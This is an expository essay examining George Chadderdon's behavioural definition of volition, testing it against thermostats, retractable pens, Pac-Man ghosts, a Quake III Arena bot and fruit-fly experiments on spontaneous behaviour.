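# Why thermostats and video-game bots count as volitional under a simple behavioural definition of choice

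## Volition, choice and the attempt to define them by behaviour

Volition is the power to choose and control one's own actions. A person uses it when deciding to stand up or keep quiet, but not when their knee jerks under a doctor's hammer. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with humans and their responsibility for their actions. Researchers who study animals or build machines want to say whether a rat, an insect or a robot chooses, and how its choosing compares with a person's. Ordinary language is only a starting point for this.

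*Assessing Machine Volition*, a 2008 paper in *Adaptive Behavior* by the cognitive scientist George Chadderdon, starts from a dictionary definition. Webster's New World Dictionary defines volition as "the power or faculty of using the will", and will as the power of making "a reasoned choice or decision" or of "controlling one's own actions". Chadderdon reads this as describing the ability of some things in the world to make a choice about an action. The action may be visible to others, such as walking or calling out, or hidden, such as attending to an object's colour instead of its shape. The word "reasoned" suggests to him that the chooser represents its reasons internally, as values or goals. However, the dictionary offers control of one's actions as an alternative and does not mention reasons there, so the definition allows both a demanding notion of volition and a much looser one.

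Several other words overlap with volition. Free will is the most contested of them, because philosophers usually treat it as something a person must have to be held morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004). Chadderdon avoids the term, since readers easily take it to mean a power to start events without being caused to do so. Autonomy is self-direction. The best explanation of what an autonomous system does lies inside it, as with a clock whose display changes, and unlike a rock that rolls down a hill. Agency is the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense, in which anything that affects something else acts on it, and a narrower, more usual sense of doing things intentionally. Many cases lie between those two senses. Ants that build a nest and a cat that stalks a bird act in a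 way that fire does not, according to the encyclopedia's entry on action, yet a long tradition distinguishes even these from what people do intentionally.

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List distinguishes free will from consciousness, the presence of subjective experience, by the point of view each requires. His three conditions for free will are that a system pursues goals, has alternatives and controls what it does. An outsider can in principle establish all three, whereas experience exists only from the point of view of the one who has it. A being could therefore have either free will or consciousness without the other. List grants that the two may well go together in living things, but he denies that one follows from the other by definition. He also acknowledges that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness.

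### Why researchers look to behaviour

In everyday speech, a voluntary act is one that somebody consciously willed, so a definition of volition that leaves out consciousness needs a defence. In *Supplementary Material for Assessing Machine Volition*, Chadderdon raises the objection that systems with no awareness could pass many of his tests. His main reply is that awareness is notoriously hard to measure, except perhaps in humans, who can describe it when asked.

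He also cites evidence that conscious willing may play a smaller part in human action than people suppose. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that the feeling of willing an act follows the processes that produce the act, and the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet recorded brain activity that preceded his subjects' awareness of being about to move. Libet himself thought that awareness still came early enough to veto the movement. Chadderdon expects consciousness to be an integral part of higher processes such as deliberation, the weighing of possible actions before performing any of them. So he omits it more for reasons of measurement than because of any finding that volition can occur without it.

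Defining choice by behaviour also lets a researcher postpone a long dispute about animal minds. The standard philosophical theory explains an action by the beliefs, desires and intentions that caused it. Donald Davidson, one of its founders, held that only creatures with language have such states; others ascribe them to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drive can sometimes explain the behaviour as well as a desire can, and a drive need not represent anything. A researcher who defines choice through desires has to settle these questions before saying whether a cat chooses. With a behavioural definition, the researcher can put the cat in the same situation twice and watch what it does. Engineers have similar motives. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*,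 measures autonomy from outward behaviour because people who deal with autonomous vehicles and weapons often lack a clear understanding of what those systems can do.

### What Chadderdon wanted from a definition

Chadderdon complained that the artificial intelligence researchers of his time had built systems with expertise in some domain but neglected the situated actor, which influences its surroundings and is influenced by them. He thought volition was necessary for intelligence, and he wanted a way to tell how much of it an animal or a machine had. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed judging machine intelligence by a single test. Chadderdon found a single criterion too blunt, so he set out to write an ordered series of tests, each of which tested for a new capacity. Brain researchers could then look for the mechanism behind each capacity, and engineers could build the capacities one at a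 time and compare their machines with animals.

The project rests on functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the system it belongs to, not what it is made of. If functionalism is right, a machine with the right organisation really chooses; otherwise, it may only imitate choosing. Chadderdon suggests that readers who reject his assumptions about causation can treat his tests as a specification for systems that simulate volition, although he doubts that the distinction between simulated and real volition would stay useful once the simulation became good enough.

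Functionalism gives only limited support to a purely behavioural definition. Functionalists care about the organisation that produces behaviour, and two systems with different organisation can behave alike, at least in the situations an observer has tried. A definition that mentions only behaviour will classify them the same way.

### Choice in a deterministic world

Chadderdon is also a compatibilist, meaning he thinks that choice can exist in a deterministic world. Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the state of the world in the distant past, fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short argument that this threatens free will. If someone acts of her own free will, she could have done otherwise. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise than they do, so nobody acts of her own free will. Some compatibilists reject the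 first premise and say that freedom never required alternatives. Others reject the second and look for a sense of "could have done otherwise" that is compatible with determinism. List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

Chadderdon borrows an illustration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the Game of Life, a mathematical game invented by John Conway, fixed, deterministic rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A large enough pattern of cells can work as a computer, and that computer can play chess. An observer can recognise the chess, and see that the pattern selects one move over others, by treating the whole pattern as a player with aims, but not by reading the rules or following single cells. Chadderdon concludes that the volition of such a system is real, because the system engages in choosing. An opponent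 of compatibilism would answer that a system whose every step is fixed cannot choose, and the example offers no independent argument against that answer. It does show the more modest point that describing a system as choosing can identify a real pattern in its behaviour, even when lower-level rules determine every step.

The later tests depend little on compatibilism. Chadderdon says engineers could build his systems with deterministic or random parts. Compatibilism matters more to the wording of the definition, because it determines what must stay the same when a system does something different.

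### From a goal to an internal state

The derivation has three steps. Chadderdon first describes volition as carrying out one behaviour rather than another, in a given situation, according to some goal. The goal may be implicit, so the system need not represent it.

He then asks what makes such behaviour a choice rather than a regular consequence of the situation. He answers that the organism may well do something else in similar surroundings. The surroundings seem to account for the behaviour of a dog that always goes left at a fork, but not for that of a dog that goes left one day and right another when the fork has not changed.

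The third step finds the source of the difference inside the system. An internal state is a condition inside a system that, together with its surroundings, fixes what it does next; hunger and fatigue are examples. With *e* for the surroundings, *s* for the internal state and *b* for the behaviour, a deterministic system obeys a rule of the form

*b* = *f*(*e*, *s*).

The rule yields one behaviour for each pair of surroundings *e* and internal state *s*. If the system behaves in two ways while *e* stays the same, then *s* must have changed. Chadderdon says that the system in effect "owns" this state, which he thinks fits the intuition that a being with volition has some responsibility for its acts. In the author's manuscript of the article, he defines volition as "the capability of exhibiting a different behavior in a sufficiently similar environmental context".

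In two endnotes, Chadderdon defends this simple definition against the argument from determinism. Following Dennett, he thinks it a mistake to read "could have been otherwise" as meaning that exactly the same state of the universe might have led to a different result. Nothing in a deterministic universe satisfies that reading, so it rules out freedom by definition. He therefore requires only that the surroundings be similar. If the organism's mental state were similar too, he would expect much the same behaviour. In the notation above, *e* stays roughly fixed while *s* can vary, which is consistent with a deterministic rule *f*.

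Classical compatibilists used this manoeuvre when they held that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards that analysis as refuted, and gives the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted it, so the analysis implies that she was able to, but she was not. The simple definition avoids this problem if it counts only the internal states that the system can actually enter, because Danielle takes the black puppy in all of those states. Chadderdon does not state this restriction, but "capability" is hard to understand without it.

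List's version of compatibilism has a stricter condition than Chadderdon's definition. List describes the agent coarsely, at the level of its beliefs and goals, and holds that description fixed. Several actions may be possible given the coarse description even though the full physical state permits only one. Chadderdon lets the internal state change between occasions, so any system whose internal state can vary in a way that affects its behaviour will meet his condition.

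The inference in the third step is also less secure than the formula implies. It is valid when the surroundings are the same and chance plays no part, but the definition requires only "sufficiently similar" surroundings, so the animal may have responded to a faint sound or smell that the observer missed. A system with random parts might also do two different things from the same internal state. "Owns" is a strong word, too, for a condition that is merely inside something. Philosophers who think that free action must have its ultimate source in the agent would add that the internal state has its own causes, which in a deterministic world go back to before the agent existed. Chadderdon claims only a degree of responsibility, and elsewhere in the paper he calls the idea of ultimate responsibility problematic.

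The first step includes the phrase "according to some goal". The final wording drops it without comment, which is a larger change. A lamp with a loose connection lights on one press of the switch and stays dark on the next, in the same room, because something inside it has shifted. The lamp satisfies the simple definition, but it would have failed at the first step because it has no goal.

### A property with or without degrees

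Chadderdon drops the simple definition. He notes that it would put thermostats and video-game bots in the same class as human beings who deliberate and plan, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that volition is a Boolean property, one that a thing either has or lacks. His example of a Boolean property is having eyes. A graded property, such as being tall, comes in degrees. If volition is graded, a thermostat and a person can both have some of it and still differ enormously.

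That response accepts the thermostat as a chooser of a very low grade. The missing goal could also mean that the definition omits a condition real choice requires, in which case a better yes-or-no definition might still be possible. An uncomfortable classification does not by itself show which explanation is right, since a definition could produce it by leaving out either a necessary condition or degrees of choice.

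## The simple definition tested on thermostats and game bots

The simple definition would class thermostats and video-game bots with people, which Chadderdon calls "troublingly inadequate." He does not work through either example, so we still need to check whether these devices satisfy the definition.

The objection could mean that thermostats should not count as having volition at all, or only that they should not count equally with people. In his supplementary material, Chadderdon imagines a critic who makes the stronger objection, protesting that thermostats have no independent will and are not even organisms. He replies that such intuitions may need re-examination. He himself objects only to counting thermostats equally with people. A device that he says has no volition would therefore count more heavily against the definition than a thermostat does.

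### Two ways of behaving differently

Context-sensitive behaviour varies with the surroundings. A running car engine has it, because the engine turns faster when the driver presses the accelerator. The simple definition instead requires different behaviour while the surroundings stay the same or nearly so.

The rule *b* = *f*(*e*, *s*), in which behaviour depends on the surroundings *e* and the internal state *s*, separates the two. Chadderdon gives his definition only in words, and the formal treatment here is an illustration of it, not his own. A system is context-sensitive if, for some one internal state, two different surroundings produce different behaviour:

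*f*(*e*₁, *s*) ≠ *f*(*e*₂, *s*).

On a strict reading, it satisfies the simple definition if, for some one set of surroundings, two internal states that it can enter produce different behaviour:

*f*(*e*, *s*₁) ≠ *f*(*e*, *s*₂).

Engineers describe many devices in the same terms. Lee and Seshia's *Introduction to Embedded Systems* defines a finite-state machine as a device with a limited number of internal states and an update function. The function takes the present state and input, and gives the output and the next state. The rule for *b* is the part of that function that gives the output.

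Context-sensitivity and the simple definition can be met independently. If an engine's speed follows the pedal instantly, each pedal position gives one speed, so the engine is context-sensitive but fails the simple definition. A clock meets the definition because its display changes from minute to minute in an unchanging room, but it isn't context-sensitive because nothing in the room affects it. Chadderdon classes both engines and clocks as non-volitional. He gives the same rank as the engine to a robot that drives straight ahead and makes a random turn whenever somebody claps. Unlike the idealised engine, the robot meets the simple definition, because the same clap can send it left or right.

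Read literally, the definition is also satisfied by a real engine, because the engine's present speed acts as an internal state. Just after the driver presses the pedal, the engine turns more slowly than it will a few seconds later with the pedal in the same position. The definition would exclude the engine only if it compared behaviour after the engine had settled, and it has no such restriction.

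### Thermostats with and without memory

A thermostat might switch the heating on when the temperature falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. Between those limits it leaves the heating as it is, so it has to store one bit that records whether the heating is on or off.

| Temperature | Heating was off | Heating was on |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C | switches on | stays on |
| 20°C | stays off | stays on |
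| 22°C | stays off | switches off |

On a cold morning the room warms from 17°C, and the heating is still on when it reaches 20°C. An hour later the room has passed 21°C and is cooling, and the heating is off when it reaches 20°C again. The thermostat measures only temperature, which is the same both times. In the notation above, *f*(20°C, on) is heating and *f*(20°C, off) is no heating, so the thermostat satisfies even the strict reading.

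Lee and Seshia describe a thermostat of this design with limits of 18°C and 22°C. Its output depends on its earlier state as well as its present input, a property engineers call hysteresis. This property qualifies the thermostat as a chooser, and its designers added it to prevent chattering, in which the heater turns on and off rapidly when the temperature is close to the target.

The thermostat passes whether its behaviour is taken to be the heater's state or the signal it sends, but at different temperatures. In Lee and Seshia's model, it sends a signal only when the heater has to change. If the signal is the behaviour, the thermostat does the same thing at 20°C whether the heating is on or off, because it sends nothing. At 18°C, it sends a signal if the heating was off and none if the heating was on, so it passes at that temperature.

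A thermostat without hysteresis has a single threshold. It heats below 20°C and does not heat at 20°C or above. Each temperature produces exactly one behaviour, so this thermostat fails the strict reading. But Chadderdon requires only "sufficiently similar" surroundings. If 19.9°C and 20.1°C are similar enough, the thermostat passes, because it heats at one and not at the other. Narrowing the tolerance would not exclude it, because any tolerance greater than zero allows some pair of temperatures on either side of 20°C. The same is true of any device with a sharp threshold.

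This outcome conflicts with the reasoning behind the definition, which was that different behaviour in similar surroundings implies a difference inside the system. Nothing relevant differs inside the single-threshold thermostat, and the 0.2-degree difference in temperature fully explains why it behaves differently.

One repair would be to count two surroundings as sufficiently similar only if the system would respond to them alike in every internal state, that is, if *f*(*e*₁, *s*) = *f*(*e*₂, *s*) for every *s*. Suppose *e*₁ and *e*₂ are similar in this sense, and a system does one thing in *e*₁ while in state *s*₁ and another in *e*₂ while in state *s*₂. In state *s*₂ it would have done the same in *e*₁ as it did in *e*₂, so *f*(*e*₁, *s*₁) ≠ *f*(*e*₁, *s*₂), and the change of state accounts for the difference. Under this rule, 19.9°C and 20.1°C are similar for the thermostat with hysteresis,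 which passes, and dissimilar for the one without, which fails.

The repaired definition requires an observer to know a good deal about how a system works before judging whether two situations are similar for it, but a behavioural definition was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such knowledge.

According to *Relay Control*, a tutorial on simple on-off controllers, noisy measurements can also cause chattering, which the tutorial treats as a problem to fix. In a room that stays at exactly 20°C, a noisy sensor may read 19.9°C one moment and 20.1°C the next, and a single-threshold thermostat will switch the heater on and off in response. If "surroundings" means the room's actual temperature, the thermostat behaves differently in identical surroundings because of something inside its own casing, so the definition would count the chattering as choice.

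### A retractable pen

Chadderdon lists ball-point pens with rocks and footballs among the things that have no volition whatsoever. But many ball-point pens are retractable, and pressing the button extends the tip if it is in and retracts it if it is out. The press is the surroundings *e*, and the position of the latch inside the pen is the internal state *s*. The pen responds to identical presses in two different ways, so it passes the strict reading without relying on the word "similar".

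The definition does not mention spontaneous activity, so it does not exclude a retractable pen just because the pen does nothing until somebody presses it. A thermostat also does not switch the heater until the temperature changes. Chadderdon excludes inanimate objects on the ground that everything they do depends immediately on external forces. This fits a football better than a retractable pen, because the outcome of the press depends on the latch as well as on the thumb.

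The pen example also bears on whether the simple definition needs degrees of volition or a further condition. Counting the pen as a very low-grade chooser, alongside the thermostat, would remove the boundary Chadderdon wants to draw between systems with a little volition and systems with none. A scale can keep the pen at the bottom only if it includes some requirement for ranking higher. Chadderdon later requires a goal, which he attributes even to thermostats.

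### The ghosts in Pac-Man

In the 1980 arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze and eats dots while four ghosts hunt it. Four larger dots, called energizers, make the ghosts edible for a short time. Chadderdon describes each ghost as having essentially two modes, EatPlayer and RunFromPlayer. A ghost approaches the player in the first and flees in the second, which begins when the player eats an energizer. He suggests that an observer who saw a ghost act differently in outwardly similar situations might well say that it had made a different choice.

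The original game's program works differently. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (2015), a players' guide that Jamey Pittman checked against the game's disassembled code, describes three modes: chase, scatter and frightened.

In chase and scatter modes, each ghost has a target tile on the grid that covers the screen. The program steers the ghost by looking one tile ahead. It rules out exits from that tile that are blocked by a wall or lead back the way the ghost came. For each remaining exit, it measures the distance from the next tile beyond to the target, and it selects the exit with the shortest distance. It breaks ties in the order up, left, down, right. Because the program looks no further ahead, a ghost sometimes takes the longer route.

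The ghosts behave differently from one another in chase mode because the program calculates their targets differently:

- Blinky's target is the tile that Pac-Man occupies.
- Pinky's target is four tiles in front of Pac-Man, except that an error in the code moves it to the left when Pac-Man is travelling up.
- Inky's target depends on Blinky as well. The program draws a line from Blinky to a point two tiles in front of Pac-Man, then extends it by the same length again.
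- Clyde's target is Pac-Man when they are at least eight tiles apart, and a tile near Clyde's home corner when they are closer.

In scatter mode, each ghost's target is a fixed tile outside the maze. The ghost cannot reach it, so it circles in the nearest corner. On the first level, the ghosts scatter for seven seconds and chase for twenty, twice. They then scatter for five seconds, chase for twenty, scatter for another five, and chase indefinitely. Frightened ghosts have no target. At each intersection, the program picks their direction with a pseudo-random number generator, which follows fixed rules but produces results that look random.

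So the frightened ghosts wander rather than flee. *JavaScript-PacMan 3D*, masswerk's description of a remake, confirms that the blue ghosts in the original games moved at random, whereas those in the remake try to get away from the player. Chadderdon's account leaves out scatter mode and wrongly gives the original ghosts the goal of avoiding the player.

Scatter mode provides a clearer example than the one he used, so the objection to the simple definition still holds despite his mistake. If Blinky approaches an intersection from below, with Pac-Man off to the left and Blinky's home corner off to the right, Blinky turns left in chase mode and right in scatter mode. The walls, the remaining dots and every character's position can be the same in both cases. If the mode is Blinky's internal state, he meets the simple definition.

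Clyde's changes of direction, by contrast, do not count as choices on the strict reading. In chase mode, distance alone determines whether he pursues Pac-Man or retreats, although to a player he "seems to do his own thing", according to Gamasutra's *The Pac-Man Dossier*, an edition of the same guide. He goes after Pac-Man from eight tiles away and heads for his corner from seven, so he works like the single-threshold thermostat, with distance in place of temperature.

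### Whose mode it is

Blinky's mode lets him pass only if it belongs to him and not to his surroundings, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. The program has one timetable for scattering and chasing, and restarts it when the player loses a life or completes a level. If the timetable is part of the surroundings, then the surroundings were different at the intersection, and Blinky merely responded to them. Chadderdon himself says that a ghost's mode represents whether a power pellet (his name for an energizer) is in effect, which is a fact about the whole game.

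Other details favour counting the ghosts as volitional, because they show that the common timetable does not by itself determine what each ghost does. Data Crystal's *Pac-Man (Arcade)/RAM map*, which lists what the machine stores at each memory address, includes an entry for Blinky's own state. Data Crystal's *Jr. Pac-Man (Arcade)/RAM map*, for a later game in the series, has a separate entry for each ghost that marks it as normal or vulnerable, but only one timer for how long the ghosts stay vulnerable. In the original game, too, the ghosts can be in different conditions at once. A ghost that Pac-Man has eaten returns to its pen as a pair of eyes while the others are still in the maze. Pittman explains that when only twenty dots remain on the first level, Blinky normally stops going to his corner during scatter periods and keeps chasing Pac-Man.

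The program's layout cannot settle where a ghost ends and its surroundings begin. An annotated listing quoted in *Pac-Man Has Parallel Universes* shows a separate movement routine for each ghost, but those routines, the timetable and the maze are all in the memory of one machine. None of them is inside a ghost the way the stored bit is inside the thermostat's casing. Someone watching the screen would probably treat the visible maze as the surroundings and attribute everything else to the ghost, while a programmer might treat the timetable as part of the game. The simple definition assumes that someone has already drawn this boundary.

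Even a ghost without a mode of its own has a direction of travel, which the program records for each ghost together with its tile. Suppose the exit nearest the target is on the left. A ghost coming from below will take it, but a ghost coming from the left must leave by another exit because it would otherwise be turning back. The two ghosts are at the same intersection with the same target, but they choose different exits because they were moving in different directions. A ghost therefore still meets the simple definition if the mode is treated as part of the game, although its direction of travel is hardly a more sophisticated internal state than the latch in a pen.

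### A bot in Quake III Arena

Quake III Arena is a shooting game in which players hunt one another through rooms and corridors. A bot is an artificial player that can take the place of a human opponent. The boundary between the bot and the game is clearer than the one around a Pac-Man ghost. J.M.P. van Waveren (2001), who developed the bot, explains in his thesis *The Quake III Arena Bot* that the game program passes it information about its surroundings as a set of variables, and the bot sends its actions back as game input.

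Van Waveren explains finite-state machines with the example of a light switch, which is either on or off. He then sketches a very simple bot with four states: attacking, chasing an enemy, gathering items and retreating. The finished bot has eleven states, which he calls nodes, and is in only one at a time. If-then rules attached to each node determine whether the bot stays there or moves to another. For example, if the bot is fighting and its enemy goes out of sight, it either chases the enemy or looks for something useful to pick up.

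A bot built as a state machine does not necessarily satisfy the simple definition. According to van Waveren, exactly one node always suits the bot's current situation best, and the bot changes nodes until it finds that one. If the situation consisted only of the bot's surroundings, they would determine the node, and the bot would only be context-sensitive.

But the situation includes the bot's own condition. A fit, well-armed bot will fight an enemy it meets, while one that is low on health or has no decent weapon may retreat from the same enemy. Health and ammunition have the same role here as hunger and fatigue have in Chadderdon's account of animals. The bot also remembers what it has seen. When an enemy disappears, a bot that decides to give chase usually goes to where it last saw the enemy. A bot in the same position that hadn't seen anyone would have no reason to go there. Both the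 retreat and the chase satisfy the strict reading.

Van Waveren prints a log of about 42 seconds of play by a bot named Grunt. An enemy comes into view at 43.3 seconds on the game clock, and Grunt fights. At 46.7 seconds, in another encounter, Grunt decides to retreat. It picks up some health, goes back on the attack, retreats again at 53.8 seconds and kills the enemy at 57 seconds while still retreating. Van Waveren attributes both retreats to Grunt's injuries. The log alone does not establish this, because Grunt and its enemy moved between these decisions, so the surroundings changed as well. The bot's rules are better evidence, because they make the decision to retreat depend on its condition.

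Chance also affects what the bot does. If the enemy is invisible and not shooting, the program draws a random number each time it applies the rules for fighting, and the bot has a one-in-five chance of abandoning the fight. Two bots with the same health, weapons and memory could therefore act differently.

Chadderdon was therefore right that game bots satisfy the simple definition. They also illustrate his complaint that it puts unequal things in one class. Grunt's decisions depend on its health, weapons, goals and what it last saw, but the definition requires only two internal states that lead to different behaviour in the same situation. A thermostat has two such states, so it qualifies as fully as Grunt does.

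### Whether the surroundings include the past

In the deterministic examples, the surroundings counted as the same only because they excluded the past. At 20°C, the heating was on in the morning because the room had been cold, and off later because the room had been hot. The pen's tip came out because the previous press had sent it in. If the surroundings include everything that has happened around the system, they differed in each pair of cases.

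The point is general. Let *s*₀ be a deterministic system's starting state, and let *g* be the rule that produces its next state from its present surroundings and present state:

*s*₁ = *g*(*e*₀, *s*₀), *s*₂ = *g*(*e*₁, *s*₁), and so on.

Putting the first equation into the second gives *s*₂ = *g*(*e*₁, *g*(*e*₀, *s*₀)), which contains no internal state except the starting one. The same substitution works for every later state. With *s*₀ fixed, the system's behaviour at any time *n* is therefore a function of its surroundings up to that time:

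*b*ₙ = *F*(*e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ).

Each history of surroundings produces exactly one behaviour, so the system never behaves differently in the same surroundings and never chooses. Lee and Seshia define finite-state machines as having a specified starting state and only one result for each combination of state and input, which are the two features the argument needs. The same would be true of a person in a deterministic world if their starting state were fixed.

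One could avoid this conclusion by allowing the starting state to vary, but then the thermostat's supposed choice depends entirely on how somebody set it. For example, two thermostats always kept at 20°C will stay in different states if one left the factory with its bit set to "on" and the other's set to "off".

Many Pac-Man players memorise long sequences of moves, called patterns, that clear a level safely. Patterns work because the same history gives the same result. The program restarts its pseudo-random number generator from the same value at the beginning of each level and after each lost life, so even frightened ghosts take the same paths when the player repeats a pattern exactly. The bonus fruit is an exception, as Pittman notes. It stays on screen for nine to ten seconds, and the exact time can vary even when the player repeats a pattern. Presumably the time depends on something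 in the machine that the pattern does not control. Still, if the surroundings include everything the player has done since the level began, the fruit comes closer to choosing under the simple definition than the ghosts do.

Counting only the recent past as part of the surroundings would not help much. A pen's latch can hold its position for years, so two pens with identical histories over the past month can still respond differently to a press. The thermostat with hysteresis has no natural time limit either. Lee and Seshia point out that slowing the temperature changes by some factor slows the thermostat's outputs by the same factor, without altering their pattern. If a room stayed between 19°C and 21°C for a week, the heating would remain on or off, as it was at the start of the week.

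They also mention a thermostat with one threshold and a minimum time that the heater must stay on or off. Once the temperature has stayed on one side of the threshold for longer than that minimum, nothing earlier makes a difference. A rule about the recent past would therefore favour the first thermostat over this one because the first has a longer memory, and the length of a thermostat's memory seems to have little to do with choice.

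The argument about history does not apply to random devices. Suppose a box throws a die internally whenever somebody presses a button, and lights a red lamp for an even number and a green one for an odd number. If the throws are truly random, two boxes with the same starting state and the same complete history can light different lamps, so the box passes whether or not the surroundings include the past.

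The simple definition therefore has a problem whether or not the past counts as part of the surroundings. If it doesn't count, any system with a single stored bit that makes a difference is volitional, including a retractable pen. If it does count and the starting state is fixed, no deterministic system is volitional, although the box with the die is. Chadderdon is a compatibilist, so he can hardly accept the second option, which would rule out human choice in a deterministic world. He has to leave the past out, and his definition then counts more things as volitional than the thermostats and bots he complained about.

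Chadderdon cites Robert Kane, who believes that free will exists and that determinism is false. Kane thinks that undetermined causes within an agent's process of choosing can make the agent ultimately responsible for some of its acts. This does not support the claim that the box chooses, because the box has no process of choosing in which chance could play a part. Dennett replies to Kane that deterministic processes would produce the same behaviour and the same experience, provided they were unpredictable. If he is right about behaviour, an observer could not tell by watching whether the box contained a real die or a deterministic procedure like the one that steers Pac-Man's frightened ghosts. But on the reading that includes the past, whether the box chooses would depend on that difference.

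## Spontaneous variation in animals and observers' judgements of choice

An animal that always responds to the same stimulus with the same movement is easy to exploit. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) gives several examples. Many fish bend into a C shape and dart away when the water pressure changes on one side of them. The tentacled snake uses this reflex by startling a fish with a rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. Earthworms crawl to the surface at the sound of a digging mole, so bait collectors imitate the sound with wooden poles and metal rods. Cockroaches are harder to exploit because they run from a puff of air at an angle that varies too much for a predator to predict.

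Brembs, a neurobiologist, concludes that evolution favours animals that vary what they do, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. Varied behaviour also helps an animal find food that a fixed routine would miss. He reserves "action" for behaviour that has no identifiable stimulus, or whose timing or strength varies so widely that "response" becomes a useless word for it. He thinks most if not all brains can choose "among different behavioural options even in the absence of differences in the environment". This is nearly the simple definition, but Brembs adds a biological reason for caring about it. A retractable pen and a thermostat also satisfy the definition, but a pen gains nothing from variation, which may keep an animal alive.

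Brembs's best-controlled example is a leech's nervous system, which experimenters removed from the body and stimulated electrically. The same stimulus sometimes produced the nerve signals for swimming and sometimes those for crawling. No unnoticed sound or smell could explain the difference, because the nervous system had no sense organs attached. This removes one objection to Chadderdon's inference from varied behaviour to a varied internal state. However, Brembs also claims that brains can choose differently given identical circumstances "and history". The leech experiment does not support this, because each stimulus came after a different series of earlier ones, just as each press of a pen does.

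Variation within a group would not be enough to show spontaneity, since each animal might have a fixed habit. Brembs cites a 1967 experiment in which the geneticist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other. Some flies ran to the light and some did not. When Benzer retested the two groups separately, the same percentage ran to the light in each, which suggests that each fly decided afresh. *Collective action or individual choice* (Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, 2021) complicates this result by reporting lasting differences between individual flies as well as spontaneity. About 70 per cent of the flies in that study walked into the bright arm of a maze and the rest into the dark one.

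### Fruit flies in a blank drum

*Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (Maye et al., 2007), which Brembs co-authored, tested whether spontaneous variation is only noise in an imperfect nervous system. The paper opposed what it called the robot hypothesis, the view that a brain converts each sensory input into a definite output and that random disturbances account for any remaining variation.

The researchers glued each fruit fly by its head and thorax to a small copper hook and fixed it in the middle of a drum 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but not go anywhere. Twenty times a second, a meter recorded how strongly it was trying to turn left or right. For 13 flies, the drum was white, evenly lit and blank, and nothing they did changed what they saw. Two comparison groups of 13 flies each could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe on the wall,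 and the other saw a uniform pattern. Every flight lasted 30 minutes.

Free-flying fruit flies change direction in sudden turns of up to 90 degrees, each lasting about a twentieth of a second. These turns appear as spikes on the meter, and the researchers analysed the intervals between the spikes.

The turning force of a fly in the blank drum fluctuated over the whole range, whereas it should have been steady if the surroundings had fixed the behaviour. Maye and colleagues argue that any remaining changes in the drum were far too small to have triggered the turns. They did not control sound, but they say it was unrelated to the flies' behaviour.

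Ruling out noise took longer, because noise comes in several forms. In a Poisson process, events happen at random around a constant average rate, as in radioactive decay. The flies produced more long intervals than a Poisson process would. In a Cox process, the average rate also drifts at random, and a simulated Cox process reproduced the flies' mixture of long and short intervals. The researchers therefore tested whether the order of the intervals mattered by shuffling them, which left their lengths unchanged. A mathematical measure of structure distinguished the flies' real sequences from shuffled ones, but it could not reliably distinguish the Cox sequences from their shuffled versions. The length of a fly's interval evidently depended in part on earlier intervals.

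More elaborate random models can have a memory of this kind. Maye and colleagues tried a cascade in which each random process sets the rate of the next. Even the best version showed weaker long-range correlations than the flies. They also fitted forecasting models to part of each record and used them to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to causes, predicted the flies' turning force better than linear ones. They took this to exclude every model that is essentially random. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* later revisited the experiment with different measures and also described the flies' behaviour as low in randomness.

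Maye and colleagues concluded that noise contributes to the turns but that the fly's brain also contains an "initiator", a small number of unstable nonlinear processes that generate behaviour from within. In the earlier notation, the surroundings *e* stay constant while the internal state *s* keeps changing by its own rule. The order in the intervals between turns is direct evidence of such a state, because something in the fly has to carry information from one turn to the next. Chadderdon could only infer an internal state from differences in behaviour.

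### How little it takes to be unpredictable

A process is unstable in this sense if tiny differences in its starting point grow rapidly. A standard textbook rule shows how, though it is not a model of the fly:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ).

Suppose a device turns left whenever *x* is below 0.5 and right otherwise, then uses the rule to calculate the next *x*. If one device starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301, they make the same first eight turns. At the ninth, *x* is about 0.448 in one and 0.719 in the other, so one goes left and the other right. An observer who could measure *x* only to two decimal places could not have predicted the difference, although nothing random happened.

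This device, which stores one number, generates its own irregular turns in constant surroundings, and the turns have an underlying order. Physical machines can do something similar. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that vary their behaviour through purely deterministic internal processes, although observers cannot work out exactly where the variation comes from. Maye and colleagues therefore go well beyond their measurements when they equate the flies' spontaneity with "voluntariness".

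The researchers do argue that the fly is special. They simulated an agent with three linked nonlinear components, one that activated the other two and two that produced left and right turns. They could adjust the agent until its output looked like a fly's or until it had the fly's nonlinear signature, but not both at once. They inferred that the signature requires a brain operating under finely tuned, unstable conditions, which evolution presumably selected. This is weak evidence because they tested only one simulated agent, and a different one might have matched the fly in both respects.

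It is also unclear how much the initiator contributes to a fly's behaviour when the fly has something to look at. *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (Censi, Straw and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for separating turns caused by outside stimuli from those that begin inside the animal. A single feature of what the fly saw explained 93 per cent of its turning decisions.

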